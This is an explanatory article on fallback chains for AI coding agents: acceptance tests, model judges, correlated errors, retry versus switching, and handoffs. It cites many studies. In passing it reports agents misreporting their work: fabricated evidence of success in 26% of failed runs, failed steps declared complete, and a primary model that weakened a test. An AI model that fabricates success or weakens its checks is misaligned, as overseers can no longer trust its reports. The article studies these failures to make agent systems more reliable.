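Suppose an agent tries 1,000 tasks and the first model fails on 200. The acceptance test detects half of these failures, so 100 wrong answers get through. A backup model retries the other 100 and solves 30, leaving 70 wrong. The test also wrongly rejects 5% of the 800 correct answers. The backup redoes those 40 tasks and gets 4 wrong. In total, 174 tasks fail, or 17.4%, compared with 20% without a backup.

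In general, the share of tasks that still fail is

a(1 − d) + ad(1 − r) + (1 − a)fh

Here, a is the primary's error rate (20% in the example), d is the share of its errors that the test detects (50%), and r is the rescue rate on those detected errors (30%). The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct results that the test flags as errors (5%), and h is the backup's error rate after a false alarm (10%).

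Raising the rescue rate to 80% lowers the result to 12.4%. With the original rescue rate, a perfect test, which detects every error and raises no false alarms, lowers the result to 14%. No test can do better with these two models, because both fail on the remaining 14%. For a longer chain, the limit is the all-fail rate that Chen measured.

The first two terms add up to a(1 − dr), so the detection and rescue rates multiply. If the test detects only half of the errors, 10% of tasks are still wrong even with a backup that never fails.

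False alarms can cancel the benefit of fallback, because the backup may fail a task that the primary got right. Fallback lowers the error rate only if adr is greater than (1 − a)fh. In the example, it fixes 30 tasks and causes errors in 4 that were correct. The backup's error rate after a false alarm is usually below its overall rate, because a task the primary got right is probably easier.

### What each acceptance test misses

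| Acceptance test | Errors it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | any wrong answer that arrives normally | a brief fault that a retry would have fixed |
| Format check | a wrong answer in the right format | a right answer in an unexpected format |
| Executable test | faults in cases the test does not cover | a valid solution the test's writer did not expect |
| The model's own confidence | mistakes the model makes every time | a right answer that varies between attempts |
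| Agreement between models | the same wrong answer from each model | a right answer that another model gets wrong |
| Another model as judge | mistakes the judge would also make | a right answer to a problem too hard for the judge |

Most frameworks use only error codes and format checks by default, so d is zero for fluent wrong answers.

Executable tests can do much better on code, but they check only the cases their writer thought of. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, grades patches with the projects' own tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the problems. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

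The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts in all, and the original tests rejected 3,959 of them. If both sets of rejections are right, the original tests caught about 64% of the wrong patches.

One problem required the Django web framework to pass on a database password as text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they did not convert other values, such as numbers, to text. Most of the 30 agents probably made this mistake, so if a stricter test had caught it, the backup would often have made it too.

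METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as poor style, so this doesn't mean that half of the patches were wrong.

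Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check that specific change. Such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

For new software, an agent often has to write the tests itself. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write Python programs, then checked whether the models' own tests exposed the faults in programs that were wrong. The tests detected 25% of the faults when the models wrote them before the code, but only about 14% when the models wrote them after the faulty code, because the models often copied the program's mistake into the expected answer. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

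Tests would probably catch ordinary faults more often, since Konstantinou and colleagues kept only the hardest fault to detect for each problem. But *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models saw faulty code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. A large set of tests may still include one that finds the fault.

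### Can a model's own confidence trigger the switch?

A harness can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking how often the answers match. This can catch random mistakes, but if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the estimate will be high.

Chen tested this method in a chain that escalated from GPT-5 nano, which was right 74.8% of the time, to Claude Opus 4.8, which was right 92.1%. GPT-5 nano answered each question five times, and the chain called Claude when confidence was low. The error detector had an AUC of 0.899, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one about 90% of the time. A detector that worked no better than chance would score 0.5.

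Chen compared the chain with random switching, which calls Claude equally often but on randomly chosen questions. Random switching also raises accuracy, because Claude is the better model, but using the detector raised it by 12.1 percentage points more. When Chen added noise to the confidence scores until the detector's AUC fell to 0.510, this advantage shrank to 1.2 percentage points.

Chen also derives an identity that explains this result. Suppose the chain switches on a share s of tasks, and the primary is wrong on a share w of those. Then

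advantage over random switching = s(w − a) + s(b′ − b)

where b′ is the backup's accuracy on the tasks it receives and b is its accuracy on all tasks. With a detector that works no better than chance, the backup receives an ordinary sample of tasks. In that case w equals a and b′ equals b, so the advantage is zero.

The second term is negative if tasks the primary gets wrong also tend to be hard for the backup. If two models each fail on 20% of tasks and the rescue rate is 30%, a perfect test triggers a switch on 20% of tasks. The primary is wrong on all of them, so the first term is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2), or 16 points. The backup solves only 30% of these tasks instead of its usual 80%, so the second term is 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.8), or −10 points. The shared failures reduce the advantage from 16 points to 6.

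When Chen used some questions to set the threshold for switching and others to test it, the detector still had an advantage of 0.114 over random switching. This does not show that the chain is more accurate than Claude alone. However, Chen found that the chain could have a lower cost per correct answer than Claude alone, for accuracy targets between the two models' own levels.

### What agreement between models misses

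A second model can expose mistakes that the primary makes every time, unless it gives the same wrong answer. But to decide when to switch, the harness needs evidence about which answer is right beyond whether the two models agree. If it keeps the answer when they agree and uses the backup's when they differ, the user always receives the backup's answer, so the chain is exactly as accurate as the backup alone.

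Asking more models makes agreement a stricter test. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer. They gave the same right answer on 290 pairs, so their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time.

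Kohli measures the loss from correlated errors with a standard formula. If k models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The most accurate model was wrong on 282 items. An acceptance test that required all nine models to agree would have caught about 90% of those errors, but it would also have rejected about 60% of that model's right answers. Some items were ambiguous even to people, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable readings.

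### How good are models as judges?

A judge reads an answer, or an agent's whole trajectory, and decides whether to accept it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that a language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial, so real ones may be harder to detect.

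The table shows the formula's results when a is 20%, r is 30% and h is 10%. These rates come from different tasks, so the results are only illustrative.

| Acceptance test | Errors detected | False alarms | Tasks sent to the backup | Tasks that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| The test in the first example | 50% | 5% | 14% | 17.4% |
| Language model judge on MATH-500 | 66.4% | 16.2% | 26% | 17.3% |
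| AceMath-7B-RM | 98.0% | 39.2% | 51% | 17.3% |
| Agreement among Kohli's nine models | 90% | 60% | 66% | 19.4% |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 20% | 14.0% |

The language model judge and AceMath leave the same share of tasks unsolved, but AceMath calls the backup about twice as often. Requiring agreement among nine models removes almost all of the benefit, because the backup redoes too many tasks the primary had already solved.

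A judge's error rates also depend on the task and the primary model. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges. The judges rejected right answers more often on hard problems, where the backup is also more likely to fail. They also missed a larger share of strong models' errors than of weaker models' errors. Upgrading the primary model may therefore lower both a and d, leaving fewer failures for the backup to fix and making them harder to find.

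*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judges were more useful on mathematics and logic than on factual questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku much more easily than it can solve one, but it usually has to know a fact already in order to check it.

### Judges that share the primary's mistakes

A judge that would make the same mistake as the primary is likely to accept the primary's answer. Suppose the primary writes a program that uses the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. If the judge works out the expected result with the same formula, the program's output will look right. The harness then never calls the backup, even if the backup would have used the correct circle.

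Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the primary model's. Results improved most when the judge came from another model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often models choose the same answers, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. For questions with m options, the agreement expected by chance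 is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first part is the chance that both pick the right answer, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong one. Then

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as two independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree.

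In the earlier example, two models each fail on 200 of 1,000 questions and both fail on 140, with the same wrong answer on 84. Assume each question has four options and each model gives its chosen option a probability of 1. The models agree on the 740 questions that both get right and on those 84, so their observed agreement is 0.824. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.653, which gives a CAPA of 0.49. If none of their wrong answers matched, CAPA would be 0.25. The backup would fail on the same 140 questions in both cases, so CAPA is more informative about a model's value as a judge than as a backup.

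Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They measured how similar each model was to the judge using CAPA, calculated from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between similarity and the judge's scores averaged 0.84, with more similar models scoring higher. Some of this reflects accuracy, since better models tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

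For example, when Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers, it accepted 71% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If the two models were equally accurate in free text, the judge accepted at least 50% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 32% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

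These results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity itself causes judges to be lenient. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability. The results are also limited to judge models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters.

### Is the problem getting worse?

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each was to the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

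*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Agreement beyond chance was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. However, the 2026 group had three frontier models and the 2024 group had none, so the increase may reflect the type of model rather than its age. Among frontier models alone, agreement rose from 0.104 in 2025 to 0.222 in 2026, but each average covers at most ten pairs.

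*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether current models would correct another model's mistakes. Five models rated texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria, with human ratings as the correct answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are LLMs. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

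A cheap fallback chain could start with a decision model, keep its confident ratings, and send the rest to a language model. On most of the data sets, low confidence was a useful sign of error. But the language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about 50% and about 48% if their errors had been independent. Chains with these backups were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold that worked best on the test data. More expensive backups from the same companies did not solve the problem.

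Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors by Jev that had several ratings. The samples were also small, with 84 confident errors for each decision model.

If the same pattern holds elsewhere, better detection will help less than the formula suggests, because the rescue rate would fall as the test caught more errors. In the first example, the test misses 100 of the primary's 200 errors. Suppose the missed errors are confident mistakes and the backup repeats 96 of them. A perfect test would then let the backup fix at most four more tasks and would prevent the four failures caused by false alarms. The error rate would fall from 17.4% to 16.6%, rather than to 14%.

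## How many failed tasks does a second model rescue?

When a backup model solves a task that the primary failed, the switch may not be the reason, because the primary might have solved it on another attempt. To measure what switching adds, a developer has to compare three options on the same failed tasks, with the same number of attempts or the same budget for each. The options are retrying with the primary, switching to a comparable model, and escalating to a stronger one.

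*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) uses a small example to show how the usual comparison, between two models and a single run of one model, can mislead. Model A solves any software issue with a probability of 70%, and model B with a probability of 60%. If B takes over whenever A fails, the two solve 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of issues, 18 percentage points more than A alone. But running A twice solves 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%.

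All issues are equally hard in that example. In another, half the issues are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. It solves half of all issues, but 90% of its failures are on hard ones. A retry therefore rescues only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the failures. The first attempt takes two runs per solved issue, and the retry takes between five and six. *The Retry Tax* (2026) also warns that repeating a task with the same model can raise the cost per completed task.

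A backup with the same success rate as the primary on each issue would also rescue 18%. Switching rescues more tasks than retrying only if the backup is better at the issues the primary tends to fail, either because it is a stronger model or because it has different strengths.

### Seven models on 500 software issues

Shi and Assunção looked for such differences in public results on SWE-bench Verified. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, had each attempted the 500 issues once in the same harness. The best model solved 76.8% of the issues, and at least one of the seven solved 86.8%. Switching would probably gain less than this 10-point gap, because there is no way to know in advance which model will succeed.

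| Policy | Gain over the best single model (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A router picks one model for each issue in advance | 0.4 | −1.8 to 2.9 |
| One fixed second model takes over after every failure | 6.9 | 4.7 to 9.2 |
| The harness always picks a model that solves the issue, if there is one | 10.0 | not given |

The best model fails on 23.2% of issues, and the fixed backup rescues about 30% of those failures (6.9/23.2). No other pair of models did better, even when chosen in hindsight. A harness that called all six other models would have rescued 43%.

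The remaining 57% of the best model's failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved. Across all seven models, that share was only 45% (448 of 994 failures), because the weaker models also failed on many issues that others solved. A stronger primary model therefore tends to leave failures that are harder for any backup to fix.

Shi and Assunção then asked whether the 10-point gap shows that different models are good at different issues. They simulated models that differed only in overall ability, working on issues that differed only in difficulty, so a stronger model had the better chance on every issue and a weaker one could beat it only by luck. Luck alone produced gaps about as large as the real one. When only one of two models solved an issue, it was the weaker one 24.6% of the time, and luck explained that rate too.

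They conclude that the 6.9-point gain comes from the extra attempt. The same backup model took every failed issue, so the gain can't have come from matching models to issues. But each model ran only once per issue, so we can't tell from the data whether retrying with the best model would have gained as much. The 6.9-point gain also requires the harness to detect every failure.

### How much can a retry fix?

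Shi and Assunção used a public collection of repeated runs to separate chance from ability. Two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, had each attempted 522 software issues at least four times. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, chance differences between runs for 42%, and one model's strengths on particular issues for only 4.6%.

These shares are not rescue rates, but the 42% can be converted into one. Suppose a model solves a given issue with probability p. The chance that it fails once and then succeeds is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single attempt on that issue. Averaging this over all issues and dividing by the model's failure rate gives

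rescue rate of a retry = c × s

where s is the model's overall success rate and c is the share of the variation that comes from chance. In the example with easy and hard issues, c is 36% and s is 50%, which gives 18%, as before.

If c were also 42% for the best of the seven newer models, a retry would rescue 0.42 × 76.8%, or about 32%, of its failures. The fixed second model rescued about 30%, so a retry could plausibly match the switch. This estimate is rough because c comes from two older models on other issues.

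Model-specific strengths do exist. Shi and Assunção used half of the repeated runs to find issues on which the weaker Llama model did better, then checked those issues in the other half. The advantage recurred 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected from luck, but on only about 15 of the 522 issues. Choosing the model that had done better on each issue in past runs raised success on new runs by just 0.09 points.

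The 4.6% may understate the gain from switching to another company's model, because both models are Llamas, and models from one family probably have more similar strengths than, for example, Claude and GPT. Shi and Assunção also have not measured how large a difference between models must be for their simulation test to detect it, so the test's negative result does not rule out moderate differences.

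Chance still affects whether newer agents succeed. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested agents on scientific software and found that 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within three attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that moving to a larger model in the same family improved results by about as much as two identical runs typically differed. One successful run by a backup model is therefore weak evidence that it is better suited to the task.

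### Can an alarm tell when to switch?

Some systems try to save time by predicting failure while the agent is still working. An alarm could then stop the run and trigger a retry or a switch to another model. To be useful, the alarm should distinguish a run that has gone wrong by chance from an issue that is too hard for the model.

Shi and Assunção trained predictors on the agents' trajectories after 10, 20 or 40 steps. The predictors ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 62% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score based only on how many other models had failed on the same issue did so 92% of the time.

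Almost all of those comparisons were between runs on different issues. When two models had attempted the same issue, the predictors ranked the runs correctly about 60% of the time, while assuming that the weaker model had failed was correct 72% of the time. When only the stronger model had failed, the predictors were right just 42% of the time. Adding the trajectory to information about the issue and the model did not measurably improve the predictions.

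Such an alarm mostly goes off on hard issues, where a retry is least likely to work. In the example with easy and hard issues, an alarm that went off on every hard issue would trigger retries with a 10% chance of success and miss the failures on easy issues, which a retry would fix 90% of the time.

These predictors were simple text classifiers and a small language model, and they did not see the task description. A larger monitor may do better, but *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports limited success with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read partial trajectories and judged whether the agent could still recover. It identified 18% of the runs that were past recovery when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It rarely raised an alarm before recovery had become impossible. For now, a good test of the completed run is a better basis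 for switching models than an alarm partway through.

### Reasoning mode or a second model?

A retry can also use the same model with its reasoning mode turned on. Many models have this mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. *Escalate on Failure* (Hudes, 2026) compared using reasoning mode with switching models on 225 programming exercises from the Aider Polyglot benchmark.

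Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the primary model, had four fast tries and received the failed test's output after each one. If all four failed, it had two tries in reasoning mode. If those failed too, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got the last two tries. Hudes ran this sequence twice, and it solved 219 exercises each time.

| Stage | Solved in run 1 | Solved in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, four fast tries | 197 of 225 | 200 of 225 |
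| Primary, two tries in reasoning mode | 20 of 28 | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek, two tries in reasoning mode | 2 of 8 | 5 of 11 |

The second model produced 2 of the 22 late solutions in one run and 5 of the 19 in the other, and reasoning mode produced the rest. Additional fast tries were much less effective. In a separate run, six more fast tries solved only 7 of the 27 exercises left unsolved after the first four tries.

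Hudes also had the primary model, still in reasoning mode, make the two tries instead of DeepSeek. It solved 215 to 217 exercises in three such runs, slightly fewer than the 219 solved with DeepSeek. Two identical runs could differ on nine exercises, so we can't tell from these totals whether the second model helped slightly.

DeepSeek looks better if the comparison includes only the exercises still unsolved after six tries. Hudes' results for each try give these totals:

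| Who made the last two tries | Exercises left | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in a new conversation (two runs) | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Primary, in the original conversation (three runs) | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Primary, in a new conversation since the fifth try (two runs) | 13 | 4 (31%) |

DeepSeek did much better than the primary model did when continuing its original conversation, but only a little better than the primary did when starting a new one. Much of DeepSeek's apparent advantage may therefore come from the fresh start. The numbers are tiny, and the same few exercises appear in several runs.

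*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gives another reason to include a fresh retry in any comparison. It tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, fresh attempts solved more problems than attempts to repair a failed program, and for the largest they solved about as many. About half of the possible gain came by the second attempt, and by the seventh, further attempts added almost nothing.

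Hudes' experiment was a hard test for DeepSeek, which always ran last and was given only exercises that were still unsolved after six tries. Its weights were also compressed to about two bits each, compared with eight for the primary model, and such compression can make a model less accurate. Hudes chose the number of tries in each stage using the same exercises as in the experiment, and ran the two-model version only twice. The exercises were small and came with complete tests, so the harness could detect failures far more easily than in most real work.

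### Tasks that every frontier model fails

A backup model can rescue even fewer failed tasks when the tasks are longer. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 programming tasks with 5 to 15 steps each. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it version by version to 5.5. Each step builds on the agent's own earlier code and has a time limit of two to four hours. An attempt succeeds only if every step passes.

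Nine models each attempted 69 tasks four times. Together they solved 31 tasks at least once and never solved the other 38. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5% of the tasks in an average attempt and 22 tasks at least once in four attempts. The other eight models, with 32 attempts per task between them, solved only 9 of the 47 tasks that Opus never solved, or 19%.

Three retries with Opus added about as many solved tasks as eight other frontier models did with more than ten times as many attempts. An average first attempt by Opus solves about 13 of the 69 tasks, and the three retries added about nine. The retries had an easier test, because they could still add tasks that Opus usually solves but had missed the first time, while the other models had only the tasks that Opus failed four times.

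The all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the overlap, since two models can fail the same task at different steps. A harness that switched models at the failed step might finish more tasks, although the backup would have to continue another model's work. The harness would also need its own test of each step, because in 52% of failed steps the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem.

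Some tasks that every model fails become solvable when someone reports what is wrong. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks under three ways of working.

| What the agent received | Tasks that all 12 models failed | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at the start | 20 | 40.3% |
| Requirements in stages | 14 | 51.6% |
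| Requirements in stages, with reports of failures | 9 | 64.1% |

The final requirements and tests were the same in all three cases, so more than half of the first 20 shared failures were within the models' abilities. Information is only part of the explanation, because agents that worked in stages also had more chances to revise. They used about two and a half times as many tokens per run when they received failure reports as when they received all the requirements at the start. The reports often didn't help, as only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first passed within two revisions.

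The choice of backup can also affect the rescue rate. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek's Flash model each solved 43 tasks with failure reports and failed 18. Based on how many tasks each pair disagreed on, the second model would have rescued between 3 and 7 of the first model's 18 failures (17% to 39%), and typically a third.

Some of those rescues were probably luck, since each model had only one run per way of working. Comparing the second and third ways suggests how much a rerun alone can do. Without failure reports, the 12 models failed 354 times. In a separate run with reports available, the same model succeeded in 119 of those cases, including 57 where it never received a report. Trying again without extra help was therefore enough in at least 16% of the failed cases.

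### When the test is wrong

Both models can fail a task because its test rejects correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which the o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%).

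In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch fails unless it happens to use the same name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

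Shi and Assunção used the same benchmark, and flawed tests could account for many of the 64 issues that none of their seven models solved. If 59.4% of those issues had flawed tests, excluding them would raise the fixed backup's rescue rate from 30% to about 44%. If all 64 did, the rate would rise to about two-thirds. The rescue rate of a retry would rise by the same proportion, so this correction favors neither option.

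The audit also found a source of false rescues. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, a Django problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes. A backup that has seen a fix in training can appear to rescue the primary on a public benchmark, but it won't have that advantage on a company's private code.

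OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's human reviewers flagged 249 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and an automated analysis flagged 200. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. Developers who want to know whether two models share a weakness are better off testing them on failed tasks from their own work.

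### How to choose a backup from 100 failures

A developer can measure rescue rates with the primary's own failures:

1. Log 100 tasks on which the primary failed, and save the starting state of each.
2. Read the tasks and replace any with a broken test or missing information.
3. From the saved state, run a fresh retry with the primary and one attempt with each candidate backup. Give all of them the same instructions, tools and time limits.
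4. Check every result as carefully as possible, and add up the cost of all attempts, including the failed ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends triggering the retry only with a failure signal that the deployed system will have. If the log includes failures found only by later human review, the measured rescue rate will cover tasks where the harness would never have called the backup.

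Suppose a run of the primary costs $1. Model B costs the same, and model C is stronger but costs $4. The test gives these invented results:

| Option | Tasks rescued out of 100 | 95% interval | Total cost | Cost per rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retry with the primary | 20 | 13% to 29% | $100 | $5.00 |
| Up to four retries with the primary | 30 | 22% to 40% | $325 | $10.83 |
| One attempt with model B | 32 | 24% to 42% | $100 | $3.13 |
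| One attempt with model C | 40 | 31% to 50% | $400 | $10.00 |

The intervals for B and the single retry overlap, but both ran on the same tasks, so the developer can compare them task by task. Suppose both rescued the same 14 tasks, B alone rescued 18 more, and the retry alone rescued 6 more. B's advantage is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 21, which is reasonable evidence that B is the better choice. If B had rescued only 24 tasks in total, the difference could easily have been luck, and the developer might keep the retry, which needs no second account or set of prompts.

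C rescues the most tasks, but the developer should compare it with other ways to spend the same money. Four retries cost slightly less than one attempt with C and rescue ten fewer tasks. If the developer tests many candidates, the winner's measured rescue rate will probably be too high, because the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Testing the winner on a second batch of failures gives a fairer estimate.

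To choose another backup after B, the developer should compare models only on the 68 tasks that B failed. The model with the second-highest total may be a poor choice if it rescues mostly the same tasks as B. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about groups of models. In the best group, members solve tasks that other members fail, and the group need not contain the strongest individual models. If C solves 12 of the 68 tasks, the extra step costs $272, or about $23 per rescue.

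The developer can also use that figure to decide when to stop. Another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of a solved task, exceeds its cost. If a solved task is worth $15, the developer should stop after B. The harness has to enforce this limit, because agents rarely stop on their own. In Zhao and colleagues' study of 1,184 failed runs, only 18% ended soon after recovery became impossible, and 26% included fabricated evidence of success.

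The cause of a failure can also help decide what to do next. Zhao and colleagues traced 57.9% of the failures to information the agent had but ignored or misread. A fresh attempt by either model could avoid such a mistake. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, which is a better reason to escalate. The remaining 9.4% came mostly from obstacles in the environment, which a second model would usually face too. These runs used 2025 models, so the shares may differ for newer ones.

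Asking a person is the better fallback when a task needs a missing password, a permission or a decision about what the user wants. It also makes sense when the retry and the backup model fail in the same way, because the test or the instructions may be wrong. The harness can send both results and the failed test to the person, who can check the test before a third attempt.

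## What does the second model take over from the first?

A rescue rate measured from a saved starting state shows how well a backup model does without the first model's work. In a handoff, the backup continues that work, which may already contain mistakes.

| What crosses the handoff | What the backup gains | How it can pass on an error |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | every message, command and result so far | a wrong diagnosis that later steps treat as settled |
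| Summary | the main findings in far less text | a false conclusion without the evidence against it |
| Edited files | finished code or documents | a bug, or a test that the primary weakened |
| Memory of earlier sessions | past choices and the user's preferences | a wrong fact or a bad habit |
| Actions in the outside world | completed steps, such as a payment | a wrong payment that the backup cannot take back |

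Even if the harness passes on no text, the second model takes over the first model's file edits and the effects of its outside actions, because both are already part of the environment it works in.

Passing on too little also causes problems. The title of *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) refers to the extra work a second agent does because the first agent's record is insufficient. The second agent may reread files, repeat tests or break something that already worked. In Pandey and Singh's test, an extreme case, the backup never knew the user's preference when it received only the last message.

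### How an inherited error becomes a shared one

Two models that would fail independently from a fresh start can fail together after a handoff. Let a be the primary's failure rate and b the backup's. Let k be the share of the primary's failures in which the backup accepts the mistake it inherits. The backup fails on all of those tasks, and on the others it fails at its usual rate, so

P(both fail) = a × (k + (1 − k) × b)

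Suppose both models fail on 20% of tasks. If the backup starts fresh, k is zero and 4% of all tasks stay unsolved, as in the earlier example. If the backup accepts the inherited mistake half the time, k is 0.5 and it fails on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the tasks it receives. The rescue rate drops from 80% to 40%, and 12% of all tasks stay unsolved. The number k resembles the beta factor in nuclear safety, except that a developer can lower k by changing what the first model passes to the backup.

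### What should a stronger model receive?

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. It paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. One model started each issue and the other took over after a preset number of steps. The study tested seven switch points, based on how long the starting model's own runs lasted on issues of similar difficulty. By the earliest point, 5% of those runs had ended, and by the latest, half had.

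The second model always started with the files the first had edited. It also received the first model's full trajectory, a summary written by the first model, a summary it wrote itself, or only a notice that another agent had worked on the task. Each model went first in some runs, second in others and worked alone in the rest, for a total of 58,000 runs.

The table shows escalation results for issues the cheap model was still working on when the switch happened. A fresh start discards the cheap model's text and files, but the cost still includes generating them.

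| What the stronger model works from | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per issue | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, cheap model only | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Files and full trajectory | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Files and the cheap model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Files and its own summary | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
| Files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
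| Fresh start | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

When the second model received the full trajectory, escalation recovered 47% of the quality gap between the two Claude models, compared with 64% when it received only the edited files. For the two GPT models, escalation recovered 36% of the gap with the full trajectory and 84% with only the edited files.

For the Claude pair, starting fresh cost less and solved more issues than continuing from the full trajectory. For the GPT pair, continuing cost less but solved 16 fewer issues per 100, so starting fresh would cost a developer about $0.93 for each additional issue solved.

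The difference in cost comes largely from the length of the history, because providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and the harness resends the history with every call. Haiku took about 80 steps per issue when it worked alone, and Luna took about 14. Opus needed a similar number of steps with Haiku's full trajectory as with Haiku's summary, but each step cost 2.2 times as much with the full trajectory.

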